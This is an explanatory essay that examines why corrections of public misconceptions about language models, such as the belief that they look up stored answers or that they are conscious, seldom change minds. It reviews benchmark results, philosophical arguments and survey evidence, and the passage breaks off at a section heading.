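# Why correcting public misconceptions about language models rarely changes minds

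## What counts as a misconception, a correction and a changed mind

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. At the extremes, some people think a language model just looks up stored answers, and others think it is conscious. Researchers, teachers and journalists tend to respond to both beliefs with facts, but people often complain that the facts make little difference.

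A misconception is a factual belief that conflicts with the best evidence available when someone holds it. A correction is a message that tells people a specific belief is false or explains why, whether or not it offers an alternative account. Both definitions are hard to apply to language models, because evidence about what the models can do goes out of date within months, and experts don't agree on what evidence would settle whether the models are conscious.

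### How a language model produces an answer

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the tokens. This calculation gives a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a trained model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it picks a marker that ends the answer.

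The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and at each position an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then show the model examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer that people rate highly. For problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and the procedure makes the steps in the successful ones more probable. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend).

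The claim that a language model "only predicts the next word" is true of the output step, where the model emits one token at a time. But it leaves out most of what matters about what the model can do, because it describes the form of the output and not the calculation behind it. To put high probability on the right digits after "4,817 × 36 =", a model has to do something equivalent to multiplying, since that product is unlikely to appear in its training text. After reinforcement learning, even "predicts" is imprecise, as that stage rewards a model for getting the answer right rather than for matching what a human writer would have put next.

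Recent models also write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and every token of that reasoning feeds into their later calculations. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs reasoning tests for AI, a model that has only been through pretraining and does no reasoning at answer time can do little more than recall patterns from its training text and interpolate between them. OpenAI's o1 and o3 systems, which did reason at answer time, were the first to make real headway on the foundation's unfamiliar puzzles. If the foundation is right, the picture of a machine retrieving stored answers was exaggerated but had a good deal of truth in it until about 2024.

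Researchers still have a poor understanding of what happens between a language model's input and its output. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that scientists do not yet know much about how the system works. Anyone correcting a layperson can describe the training and the output step with confidence, but can say much less about the processing that leads to the output.

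### A belief that performance can test

A language model that only looked up stored answers would fail at problems for which nobody had stored one. The ARC Prize Foundation builds such problems. Its ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a collection of 135 small turn-based games on a coloured grid, without words or numbers and unlike existing video games. The player, a person or a model, gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private so that developers cannot train on them. It had ten members of the public try each game, and considered only games that at least two of the ten finished the first time they encountered them.

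The scoring is stricter than a count of games won. For each level that a model completes, the foundation divides the number of actions a capable human tester needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1% for that level. The foundation caps the ratio at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the total score. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count more than early ones. In a five-level game, a model that finished only the easy first level at human speed would earn about 7%.

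At release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%. A teacher would have been right to tell a class that month that the best models scored under 1% on new puzzle games that people can solve.

The statement stopped being true before August. ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's dated table of scores, lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July. GPT-6 reached 99.95% on 2 September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November.

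That last figure needs a qualification, which shows how hard it is to state a fact about capability in one line. A model takes a test inside a harness, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this is the software that sets which tools the model can use and what information it keeps between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the standard one, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra also got its 100% with the adapter, and scored 70.3% without it.

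ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. One shows how models compare under identical minimal conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, from July, argues for the adapted test because commercial developers fit the harness to the model anyway. The choice hardly matters for the teacher, because the March statement is now wrong by a factor of more than a hundred on either setup.

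The result also surprised ARC Prize, which built the test. Before the launch, it had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence against the stored-answers view, but weaker evidence for broad claims about what the models can do, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize declined to call the result general intelligence. Marcus found the system impressive and asked how robust the ability would be outside such tests.

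Because the definition of a misperception includes the words "at the time someone holds it", a belief can start out correct and later become a misperception. A person who learned the March figure and repeated it in November held a misperception, though nobody had misled them and they had not reasoned badly. A correction written in March for people who thought too highly of the models would have been spreading the opposite error by autumn.

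### A belief with no agreed test

No benchmark score would settle whether a language model is conscious. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers and American adults. They use "subjective experience" to mean that there is something it is like to be the system. Consciousness is the capacity for such experience, and sentience is the capacity for experience that feels good or bad. Looking at a white wall, for example, might be a conscious experience without being pleasant or unpleasant. Surveys and everyday speech often treat the two as the same.

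Comșa (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that the question of whether AI can be conscious cannot at present be answered directly. Neuroscience has many theories of consciousness but none that the field accepts, and a large experiment that tested two leading theories against each other gave mixed results. Philosophers also disagree. Computational functionalism holds that mental states are computations, in which case a machine could have them. Biological naturalism ties consciousness to features of living things that are not computations, which would rule out current AI. Researchers can draw up a list of indicators from the theories and check a system against it, but the same system may count as conscious under one theory and not under another. Most experts think current systems are probably not conscious, and the AI researchers whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed in 2024 gave a median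 estimate of 1%, but nobody has an instrument to check such judgements.

A chatbot's own answer is poor evidence of whether it has experiences. When Comșa asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026, it answered with a flat no, but developers usually train their models to answer this question in a safe and neutral way. A yes would be no better as evidence, because models learn from text in which people describe their experiences.

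A correction that says "Chatbots are not conscious" goes further than the evidence. An accurate one would say that there is little evidence that current chatbots are conscious, that most experts doubt it, and that no accepted theory could settle the question. This is close to what Comșa asks of developers and scientists, who in her view should acknowledge the uncertainty openly. It is also a much weaker message, since a believer can agree with all of it and go on believing. Corrections are easier to support when they address factual claims around the belief, such as that a chatbot's own testimony proves it is conscious, or that most experts think current models are conscious. The belief itself is a misperception mainly when it is held with certainty. Being sure that a chatbot feels pain goes beyond the evidence, as does being sure that no machine could ever feel anything, but thinking it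 just possible that a chatbot feels pain does not.

Correcting one extreme can push people towards the other. People often answer the claim that a chatbot is conscious by saying that it is just a statistical predictor of strings. Functionalists and their opponents dispute whether that description rules out consciousness, and a listener who accepts this answer has moved a step towards believing that the chatbot is trivial.

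### Mistaken but possibly blameless

In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026), a philosopher at Utrecht University, questions the assumption, implied by talk of correction, that people who call a chatbot conscious have done something wrong. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that the statement "the chatbot is conscious" can express. A company may hint that its companion app cares about users while a help page denies that the app is sentient. Survey respondents may tick the answer that seems expected, and members of a fan forum may say it out of loyalty. Some users play along, as one does with a cartoon character. Others adopt consciousness as a working assumption, as a precaution, without judging it true. The remaining five are a half-formed belief that conflicts with the person's other reactions, a full belief that would change in response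 to evidence, a biased belief that resists evidence, and two degrees of delusion.

A respondent may call a chatbot conscious, read a correction, and then say it is not, without having changed their mind. If the first answer was an attempt to give the expected reply, there was no belief to change, and the correction changed what the respondent thinks the researcher expects. Peters points out that studies of the question have so far relied entirely on self-reports.

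Peters argues that even when people really believe a language model is conscious, it may be nobody's fault. People infer consciousness in one another from behaviour, so it is not unreasonable for a newcomer to infer it from fluent, humanlike conversation, provided they would drop the belief on seeing better evidence. The harder case is someone who has heard an expert deny it and still believes it. For this case Peters borrows the idea of epistemic innocence from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. An irrational belief is epistemically innocent if it gives the person significant help in gaining or keeping knowledge, and if they could not get the same help from a less irrational belief available to them. An alternative may be unavailable because the person cannot arrive at it, because giving up the old belief would hurt too much, or because the better explanation makes no sense to them.

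Some newcomers fit because they cannot conceive how a computer could talk like this without a mind, so an expert's denial leaves them unable to explain the conversation and less confident in their reading of other people. A bereaved or isolated user may also fit, if the sense of being understood keeps them talking, remembering and coping. Peters does not excuse the user who could easily accept that the chatbot is a machine but finds it more fun not to, nor the engineer who knows the evidence and believes anyway because the belief flatters the product. Still, people who lack this innocence are not necessarily to blame. Blame requires that they failed in some duty, such as looking for evidence, and had no excuse, and part of a user's excuse is that developers designed the chatbot to seem human.

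The argument is conceptual, so it shows that blameless error is possible but not how common it is. The notion of a benefit to knowledge is also loose. If lower anxiety counts whenever it helps a person think, many comforting falsehoods might qualify. Peters concedes that the harms of a delusion may vastly outweigh any benefits, and advises referring people with delusions to mental-health experts, which is different from correcting them.

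Peters adds the practical worry that correction may do harm. In one study of users of the companion chatbot Replika, those who rated the bots as more conscious and humanlike also viewed the technology more positively and reported better effects on their relationships and mood. This association does not show that people would lose the benefit if they lost the belief. Other users became less inclined to seek human company. The case of the newcomer seems more useful to anyone designing corrections, because the obstacle there is a missing explanation. An account of how a program trained on human writing comes to sound human might supply that explanation, which a bare denial does not.

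### Four measures of a changed mind

A correction can change a person's factual beliefs, attitudes or policy preferences. A factual belief is something they hold to be true, for example that a language model can solve a problem that was not in its training data. An attitude is how they feel about language models, such as whether they like, trust or fear them. A policy preference is what they want government to do about them. A message can change one of these without changing the others.

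It also isn't obvious which way the others should move. Someone who thought chatbots only retrieve stored answers, and who now accepts that they solve new puzzles, might come to admire the technology or fear it. Either reaction could go with a wish for stricter rules, or for none. Comșa cites a study by Colombatto and colleagues which found that attributing consciousness to a chatbot may go with less willingness to take its advice, although one might expect it to go with more trust. Researchers who record a change in belief therefore can't infer the person's attitude from it and have to ask about it directly.

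The fourth measure is durability, meaning whether a change lasts for days or months after the message. People usually mean something lasting by a changed mind, so an answer that shifts during a questionnaire and then drifts back is only a limited success. A correction can also fall short by causing a backfire effect, which makes people believe the false claim more strongly than before, or through continued influence, in which people accept the correction but the false claim still shapes their reasoning.

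The claim that correcting misconceptions about language models rarely changes minds is therefore four claims, about factual beliefs, attitudes, policy preferences and durability. Evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest. Durability can even be a drawback when the facts are about capability, since the pupil who remembered the March lesson best would have been the most wrong by November.

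## Surveys on whether people think language models are conscious

The Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit that studies attitudes to animals and AI, has asked US adults the same question in five surveys since 2021: "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist are sentient?" People can answer yes, no or not sure. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, 18% said yes. In November 2026, 17% did, according to the institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026).

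The institute recruited a new, nationally representative sample each time: 1,232 people in November and December 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. Each survey has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Gault (2026) notes in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* that the questionnaire stayed the same, so changes in wording can't have hidden a trend. Answers on whether robots or AIs could ever be sentient also hardly changed, with 35% saying yes in both 2021 and 2024.

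### What a flat line can show

In 2022 a Google engineer said publicly that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, and experts publicly disagreed. Chatbots then became common. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that the share of US adults who use them rose from 33% to 49% in two years. Afterward, about as many people as before said that some AI is sentient, which could be read as resistance to information.

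The flat line does rule out a large net shift. Anyone who expected talking machines to convince the public that machines have feelings, or expected familiarity or expert denials to dispel that belief, has to explain the lack of change. The survey can detect change, since agreement that sentient machines will be harmful to people rose from 69% to more than 82% over the same five years.

But the samples are too small to rule out modest shifts. With about 1,200 to 1,300 people surveyed in each of 2021 and 2026, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of roughly four points to a rise of roughly two. A four-point fall would reduce the share of believers by about a fifth, which most people who design corrections would consider a good result.

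The institute also interviewed different people each time, so the totals don't measure how many people changed their minds. If a third of the original 18% gave up the belief and another 6% of the population took it up, the total would still be 18%, the same as if nobody had changed their mind. Telling these cases apart would require interviewing the same people again.

The survey also has no record of who received a correction. The closest item is about other people's opinions, and in 2026 almost 70% of respondents agreed that "most people who are important to me think that robots/AIs cannot have feelings". Respondents could believe this without having heard an expert explain why a fluent chatbot might not feel anything, so the survey can't show that such explanations fail.

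The technology people were judging also changed. Respondents in 2021 could not have had ChatGPT in mind, so someone who answered no in both 2021 and 2026 would have given the same answer about far more humanlike machines. Even now, "robots/AIs" can refer to many technologies. When Pew asked Americans in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In a supplementary survey in 2023, the Sentience Institute asked, "Do you think ChatGPT is sentient?" Only 10% said yes, about half the share who said yes about AI in general that year. The 17% is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how many people think a language model is sentient.

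Opinions about whether machines feel things rose and fell between 2021 and 2026, while the yes-or-no figure for sentience stayed steady. Sentience Institute's report on the 2023 survey found significant changes in nine of its 93 comparisons with 2021. For example, people saw more mind in existing AI, including more capacity to think analytically. More people also saw AI as having emotions and feelings. By 2026 those answers had fallen back to their 2021 level, although people were using AI far more. It is unclear whether information contributed to the fall, since the institute's respondents also reported feeling less socially connected to AI and more afraid of it.

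Survey answers depend more on who is sampled than on when the survey is run. In late 2024 the institute ran its survey twice, once with its usual commercial panels and once with 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where many psychologists recruit paid participants. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compare the two in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. In the usual sample, 17% said that sentient AIs exist, 45% said they don't and 38% were not sure. On Prolific, the figures were 11%, 64% and 25%. The Prolific participants were more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI, and 64% of them had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample.

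The researchers could not explain the gap between the samples by measured differences in age, sex, income, politics or experience with AI. Familiarity with AI probably doesn't explain why Prolific participants are more sceptical, because people in the data with more exposure to AI tended to attribute *more* mind to it. Something else about people who take surveys on Prolific seems to make them doubtful, which is a problem for the whole literature because so much of it relies on that website.

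### Researchers and the public

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues compared the views of 825 US adults with those of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They gave everyone the same definition of subjective experience and asked some respondents how likely it was that AI systems already had it, would have it by 2034 and would have it by 2100.

| AI systems have subjective experience | AI researchers: median (mean) | US adults: median (mean) |
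|---|---|---|
| In May 2024 | 1% (12%) | 5% (16%) |
| By 2034 | 25% (34%) | 30% (36%) |
| By 2100 | 70% (61%) | 60% (58%) |

Other respondents saw a probability and had to name a year. For a 50% chance, the median answer was 2050 among both researchers and the public. The two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly across the two versions of the question.

A correction can therefore change little. Bringing the typical American all the way to the typical researcher's view would lower their estimate of the probability that current systems are conscious from 5% to 1%. Researchers aren't the final authority on consciousness, but journalists would usually quote them to counter a credulous public.

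The means are much higher than the medians because a minority in each group gave high answers. Half of the researchers gave 1% or less, so for the mean to reach 12%, the other half must have averaged at least 23%. These data suggest that most experts think current AI isn't conscious, but that experts don't all consider the chance negligible.

The groups did differ on whether AI will never have subjective experience. The median researcher put the chance that it never will at 10%, and the median member of the public put it at 25%. They also differed on which tasks require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but no task on the list got a majority among the researchers. Someone who holds the public's view and then learns that a language model can write a good novel has a reason to conclude that the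 model is conscious. Correcting an underestimate of what the models can do might therefore produce another belief that needs correcting.

A smaller survey from 2025 seems to reverse the comparison. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) asked, "Do you think that AI is capable of thinking and being conscious?", with answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The 76 practitioners, who worked on AI in universities and companies, averaged 2.22, and the 212 members of the public averaged 1.44. Both groups leaned towards no, the practitioners less strongly. The public's average implies that at least 56% of them chose the lowest answer.

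The two surveys can be reconciled if respondents took "capable of" to mean what AI could do in principle. The researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues were also more open than the public to AI having experience one day, though they gave a lower median probability that current systems have it. Loakman and Lin describe the question as covering what AI models are or will become capable of.

The sample is a worse problem than the wording. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and a site where people answer each other's surveys, and asked everyone to pass the link on. Most respondents were Europeans, over half were millennials, and 30% of those classed as the public worked in technology. Of that public group, 83% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, which may have made them reluctant to attribute consciousness to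 it. The result is a good reason to doubt that technical knowledge automatically makes people more dismissive of AI consciousness, but it can't be used to estimate how common these views are in any country.

### The claim that most people think ChatGPT is conscious

In the summer of 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). 67% chose a number above 1, and people who used ChatGPT more often gave higher ratings. The study, published in 2024, is still the usual source for the claim that most people think chatbots are conscious.

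Press coverage treated any rating above the minimum as a belief that the models are conscious. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, announced that two thirds of people thought tools like ChatGPT had "some degree of consciousness", and quoted Colombatto as saying that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* opened with the claim that most people believe the models have conscious experiences "just like humans". The 67% figure can't support this, because it includes everyone who marked 2 or higher.

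The two outlets also interpreted the scale differently. Live Science described it as a measure of confidence, with 100 meaning absolutely sure that ChatGPT is conscious. The university's phrase "some degree" implies that it measures how conscious ChatGPT is. A person who marks 20 may mean "there is a one-in-five chance that it is conscious", "it is definitely conscious, but only faintly", or perhaps just "low". Someone who doubts that ChatGPT is conscious and someone who is sure it is could therefore give the same answer.

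A follow-up shows how low a typical rating is. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, used the same scale with 410 US adults from Prolific in July and August 2024. This time 43% chose 1 and 57% chose something higher. The mean was 21.5 but the median was 6, so half of the participants put ChatGPT in the bottom 6% of the scale. They made a clear distinction between cleverness and feeling as well. Capacities such as memory, reasoning and planning got an average rating of 59, while fear, pleasure, hope and the like got 12. (This is a further difficulty with Loakman and Lin's question. It asks about thinking and consciousness together, and many people would say yes to one and no to the other.)

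The share of participants who flatly denied consciousness rose from 33% in the first study to 43% in the second. The second study also included an advice task, but the task is unlikely to explain the increase, because participants who did it first gave slightly higher ratings than the rest. Although there are only two samples, the change fits the Sentience Institute's finding that people came to see less emotion in AI after 2023.

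The link between use and belief should also be interpreted cautiously. If using chatbots strongly raised belief in their consciousness, a large rise in use should have raised the national figure, but it didn't. People already inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT may have used it more, or some other influence may have offset the effect of use.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

The 67% and 17% figures can both be right. In the invented example below, a researcher asks ten people, who each have a settled opinion, whether ChatGPT is conscious, and words the question in three different ways.

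| Person | Is it conscious? | How probable is it? | Rating from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0% | 1 |
| B | No | 0% | 1 |
| C | No | 0% | 1 |
| D | No | 1% | 1 |
| E | Not sure | 5% | 5 |
| F | Not sure | 5% | 7 |
| G | Not sure | 10% | 15 |
| H | Not sure | 15% | 25 |
| I | Yes | 55% | 70 |
| J | Yes | 70% | 85 |

On the first form, 20% think that ChatGPT is conscious, close to the 17% in the Sentience Institute's survey. On the second, the median probability is 5% and the mean is 16%, matching the results from Dreksler and colleagues. On the third, 60% have "attributed some consciousness" to it, with a median rating of 6 and a mean of 21, close to the 57%, 6 and 21.5 that Colombatto and colleagues found. A journalist could report the same ten people's answers as "One in five think ChatGPT is conscious", "Public sees 5% chance of conscious AI" or "Most people think ChatGPT is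 conscious".

Most of the difference comes from respondents E, F, G and H. On the first form, they can tick a box to say they are uncertain. The rating scale has no such box, so they have to choose a number, and 99 of the 100 numbers count as attributing consciousness. A probability question records their views best, if people can think in probabilities, because it separates someone who puts the chance of consciousness at 5% from someone who puts it at 55%.

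Real respondents' answers also depend on the form of the question. Colombatto and colleagues recruited participants from Prolific in the summer of 2024, and Pauketat and colleagues surveyed people from Prolific a few months later. In the first group, 57% rated ChatGPT above the minimum on the rating scale. In the second, 11% answered yes when asked whether any robot or AI is sentient, and 64% answered no. The second question's broader subject should have made its figure higher, since in 2023 the question about any robot or AI got about twice as many yes answers as the one about ChatGPT. So the form of the question probably accounts for most of the gap.

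The same problem affects experiments that test corrections. A researcher who counts yes answers will miss the effect of a message that moves person J from 70% to 55%. If the researcher counts ratings above 1 instead, a drop from 5 to 1 for person E will be recorded as a success, though E never believed the claim.

### Surveys outside the United States

*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports an online survey of 1,736 people across Poland, who rated ChatGPT's consciousness from 1 to 100. As in the American survey, most people chose a rating above the minimum, in this case 74%. Older and better-educated people were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning people slightly less. The sample was almost six times the size of Colombatto and Fleming's, so the survey is good evidence that only a minority of people in Poland flatly deny that ChatGPT is conscious. It is no better than the American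 survey as evidence of belief, because the 74% counts a rating of 2 the same as a rating of 100.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs an international series of surveys called Global Dialogues, asked about experience instead of opinion. CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that 36.3% of participants, who came from more than 70 countries, had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". Because the item combines two experiences, the figure doesn't show how many people felt that an AI seemed conscious. A person may feel understood by a chatbot, or by a novel, without thinking that it is conscious.

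The participants' own explanations suggest that many did mean something like this. When CIP asked what the AI had said or done to give that impression, some popular answers described a useful assistant. For example, 45 participants agreed that it "was able to give the feedback I expected", and 38 agreed that it selected the tasks a person needed. Other answers were closer to a belief about minds, such as one about the AI saying that it understands human feelings, which 39 participants agreed with.

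CIP also reports that 93% to 100% of people in Arabic-speaking regions agreed with a statement that AI is a well-oiled machine without consciousness, compared with 19% to 22% in Southern Europe. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But Agnew, CIP's research director, gives a sample of 1,024 for related questions in the same research. That is about 15 people per country across 70 countries, so the regional percentages may be based on a few dozen people each. Translation could also have affected the answers, because the statement combines an image, a prediction about oneself and a denial of consciousness.

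None of these surveys gives a figure from outside the United States that can be compared with the Sentience Institute's 17%. To get one, someone would have to ask a representative sample in each country the plain yes-or-no question or, better, a probability question.

### How many people firmly believe it

People who answered yes in the Sentience Institute's survey weren't necessarily sure. Some yes answers are also probably noise, as in any online survey. Colombatto and colleagues dropped 82 of their 500 recruits for failing attention checks. If one in ten respondents picked one of three answers at random, about 3% of all respondents would say yes by chance.

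Dreksler and colleagues' figures allow a rough upper limit on firm belief. Say that a firm believer is someone who gives at least a 90% probability that AI systems already have subjective experience. For any set of answers with mean m and standard deviation s (a measure of how widely the answers spread), the share at or above a threshold t can't be larger than

s² ÷ (s² + (t − m)²)

For the US public, the mean was 16.26 and the standard deviation 23.70, so at most about 9% could have answered 90 or higher. The same limit for the researchers is about 8%. The true shares are probably smaller, because the limit is reached only if everyone below 90 gave the same answer, which they plainly didn't. Allowing for sampling error, firm believers were at most about one in ten American adults in 2024, and quite possibly only a few in a hundred. Around one in six would say yes if pressed for a simple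 answer, and fewer would if the question named ChatGPT.

People who are certain that a chatbot has feelings are uncommon, so a nationally representative experiment on correcting that belief would include few of them. Far more people are unsure (38% in the institute's 2024 survey), and they have no misperception to correct.

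## Surveys on what people think language models can do and how they work

Many more people believe that a chatbot looks up stored answers than are certain that it has feelings. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a tool like ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. Of those surveyed, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28% said it guesses what words should come next from patterns it has learned.

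Regular chatbot users did no better. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) reanalysed the institute's public dataset and found that 27% of regular users chose word prediction and 44% chose the database. About 30% of the sample used chatbots at least sometimes. If those are the regular users, everyone else must have averaged about 28% and 45%, which is no real difference in a poll with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Users see a chatbot's answers but not the calculation behind them, so it isn't surprising that using one teaches people little about how it works.

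The poll is more than a year old. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week when Elon University surveyed them in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025. If using a chatbot doesn't correct the database belief, this growth probably hasn't made the belief much less common. But the Elon figures are far above Searchlight's 30%, so the two surveys must differ in whom they reached or whom they counted as a user. The comparison between users and non-users is only as reliable as the definition of a user.

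Respondents knew much more about what chatbots do than about how they learn to write. Asked what chatbots do, 86% said they write and answer questions with text, while 5% thought they mainly play video games. Asked how chatbots learn to write, 39% chose the best answer, which was that chatbots read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. A third thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Graduates and frequent users did better on this question, and older people tended to choose the programmers' rules.

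Since 39% and 72% add up to 111%, at least 11% of the sample must have been right about how the models are trained and wrong about how they answer. The two beliefs are compatible, because someone who hears that a program has read the whole internet may imagine that it stores the pages and looks up the right one later. A correction that only describes the training would not change that belief.

### How wrong the database answer is

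A complete table of answers would be too large to exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible questions of ten tokens, and even if only one in a billion billion made sense, the table would need 10²⁹ entries. Models do reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, and Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats this as the true part of the belief that they only memorise.

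The belief is also partly true of the product, as distinct from the model. Lin distinguishes between information in the model's weights, in the text it is currently working on, and in outside sources that the product searches, such as web pages. A respondent who had watched a chatbot search the web and list its sources had decent grounds for saying that it looks things up. "The exact answer" would still be wrong, because the model composes a reply from what the search returns. The poll offered no option for a system that both looks things up and composes its replies.

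Choosing word prediction also doesn't prove that someone understands a language model. "Just autocomplete" is first on Lin's list of misconceptions, so the 28% may include both people who understand the models fairly well and people who are repeating a slogan. The four shares add up to 100%, so they don't include anyone who said they didn't know. A person answering at random would have picked word prediction a quarter of the time.

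Professional bodies can also encourage the idea that a language model works like a lookup table. Lin examined academic publishers' AI policies and found that SAGE warns authors that a model could reproduce large chunks of existing text without citing them. This can happen, but Lin argues that focusing on it reinforces the lookup-table idea and draws attention away from more common problems, such as uncredited paraphrase. Lin's paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how many people hold any of the six misconceptions.

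### What a database believer expects a chatbot to do

People who say that the public "doesn't get" AI conflate several things, each of which can occur without the others. An error about mechanism is a false belief about how a system produces its answers, such as thinking that a chatbot consults a database. Underestimation is thinking that a system can't do something it can do, and overestimation is the reverse. Dislike is an attitude, so it can't be true or false.

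A hypothetical librarian who thinks that ChatGPT looks everything up would trust the references it supplies, since a database wouldn't contain books that nobody wrote. The librarian would also expect it to be unable to solve a logic puzzle composed that morning, since nobody could have stored the solution. The same mistaken belief leads the librarian to overestimate the reliability of ChatGPT's references and underestimate its ability to solve new puzzles. The librarian may also resent the whole technology, or love it.

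The 45% who said that AI looks up exact answers in a database were not expressing a low opinion of it, since such a machine would be more dependable than a real language model. Mishra worries that people who believe in the database will trust invented answers. Choosing the prewritten script more plausibly reflects a low opinion, but some respondents may have been thinking of an airline's old customer-service bot, which did work from a script.

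Mishra's worry is reasonable, but the figures don't test it. A test would compare how much chatbot answers are trusted by people who think they come from a database and by people who think they come from word prediction, ideally on questions the chatbot gets wrong. Lin cites nationally representative research in which the metaphors people use for AI were related to their trust in it and their willingness to adopt it. This makes a link plausible, but it doesn't show what effect the database belief in particular has.

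The Searchlight question that comes closest to measuring overestimation is about "hallucination", the usual term for a model stating something false as if it were fact. 51% of respondents knew what it meant. Of the rest, 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. The question tested vocabulary, so it is weak support for Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case may never have heard the term. Non-users did slightly better than users, 52% against 49%, but the gap is too small to mean much with groups of this size.

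### What people are rating when they rate "AI"

The Searchlight pollsters named the kind of tool they meant, but most surveys about ability refer only to "AI", which can cover many technologies. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) sorted the answers that 5,119 US adults gave in their own words to the Pew question mentioned earlier, on which technology first comes to mind. Three in ten named chatbots, 7% named images and videos, 6% named generative AI or language models, and only 3% named search engines.

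The question measures what people associate with AI, so the answers don't show how much they know about it. Someone who thinks first of *The Terminator* may still know perfectly well what ChatGPT can do. The question is still useful for interpreting other surveys, because it shows that most Americans would not think first of a chatbot when answering a question about AI. Another 4% gave a negative view of AI when Pew had asked only for a technology, which suggests that dislike of AI can easily affect answers to questions about other subjects.

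This may have happened with creativity. In their 2025 survey, Loakman and Lin asked whether AI models can be creative, and 74% of the public strongly denied it, compared with 32% of practitioners. Chance can't explain a difference of 42 points, even in samples of 212 and 76. But the respondents were the volunteers described earlier, who were unusually hostile to AI. Given a list of areas of life that AI might benefit, such as healthcare and education, 56% of the public group and 21% of practitioners said it brought a net benefit to none of them.

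The larger problem is that "creative" can mean producing new and worthwhile ideas, or expressing an intention or an experience. Denying that models are creative in the first sense is a claim about ability, which anyone can check against what the models write. A denial in the second sense is closer to the view that models aren't conscious, which their writing can't refute. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners use the first meaning more often and are readier to call a new combination of old material creative. Two people could therefore agree that a model's short story is original and good but disagree about whether the model is creative. Some respondents may be underestimating the models, but the finding can't show how many.

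In their rules for authors, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science say that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin objects that this wording treats a mix of different skills as a single ability that a system either has completely or lacks. Lin wants the publishers to name the tasks and say how reliably a given system performs them.

### The public and Anthropic's staff

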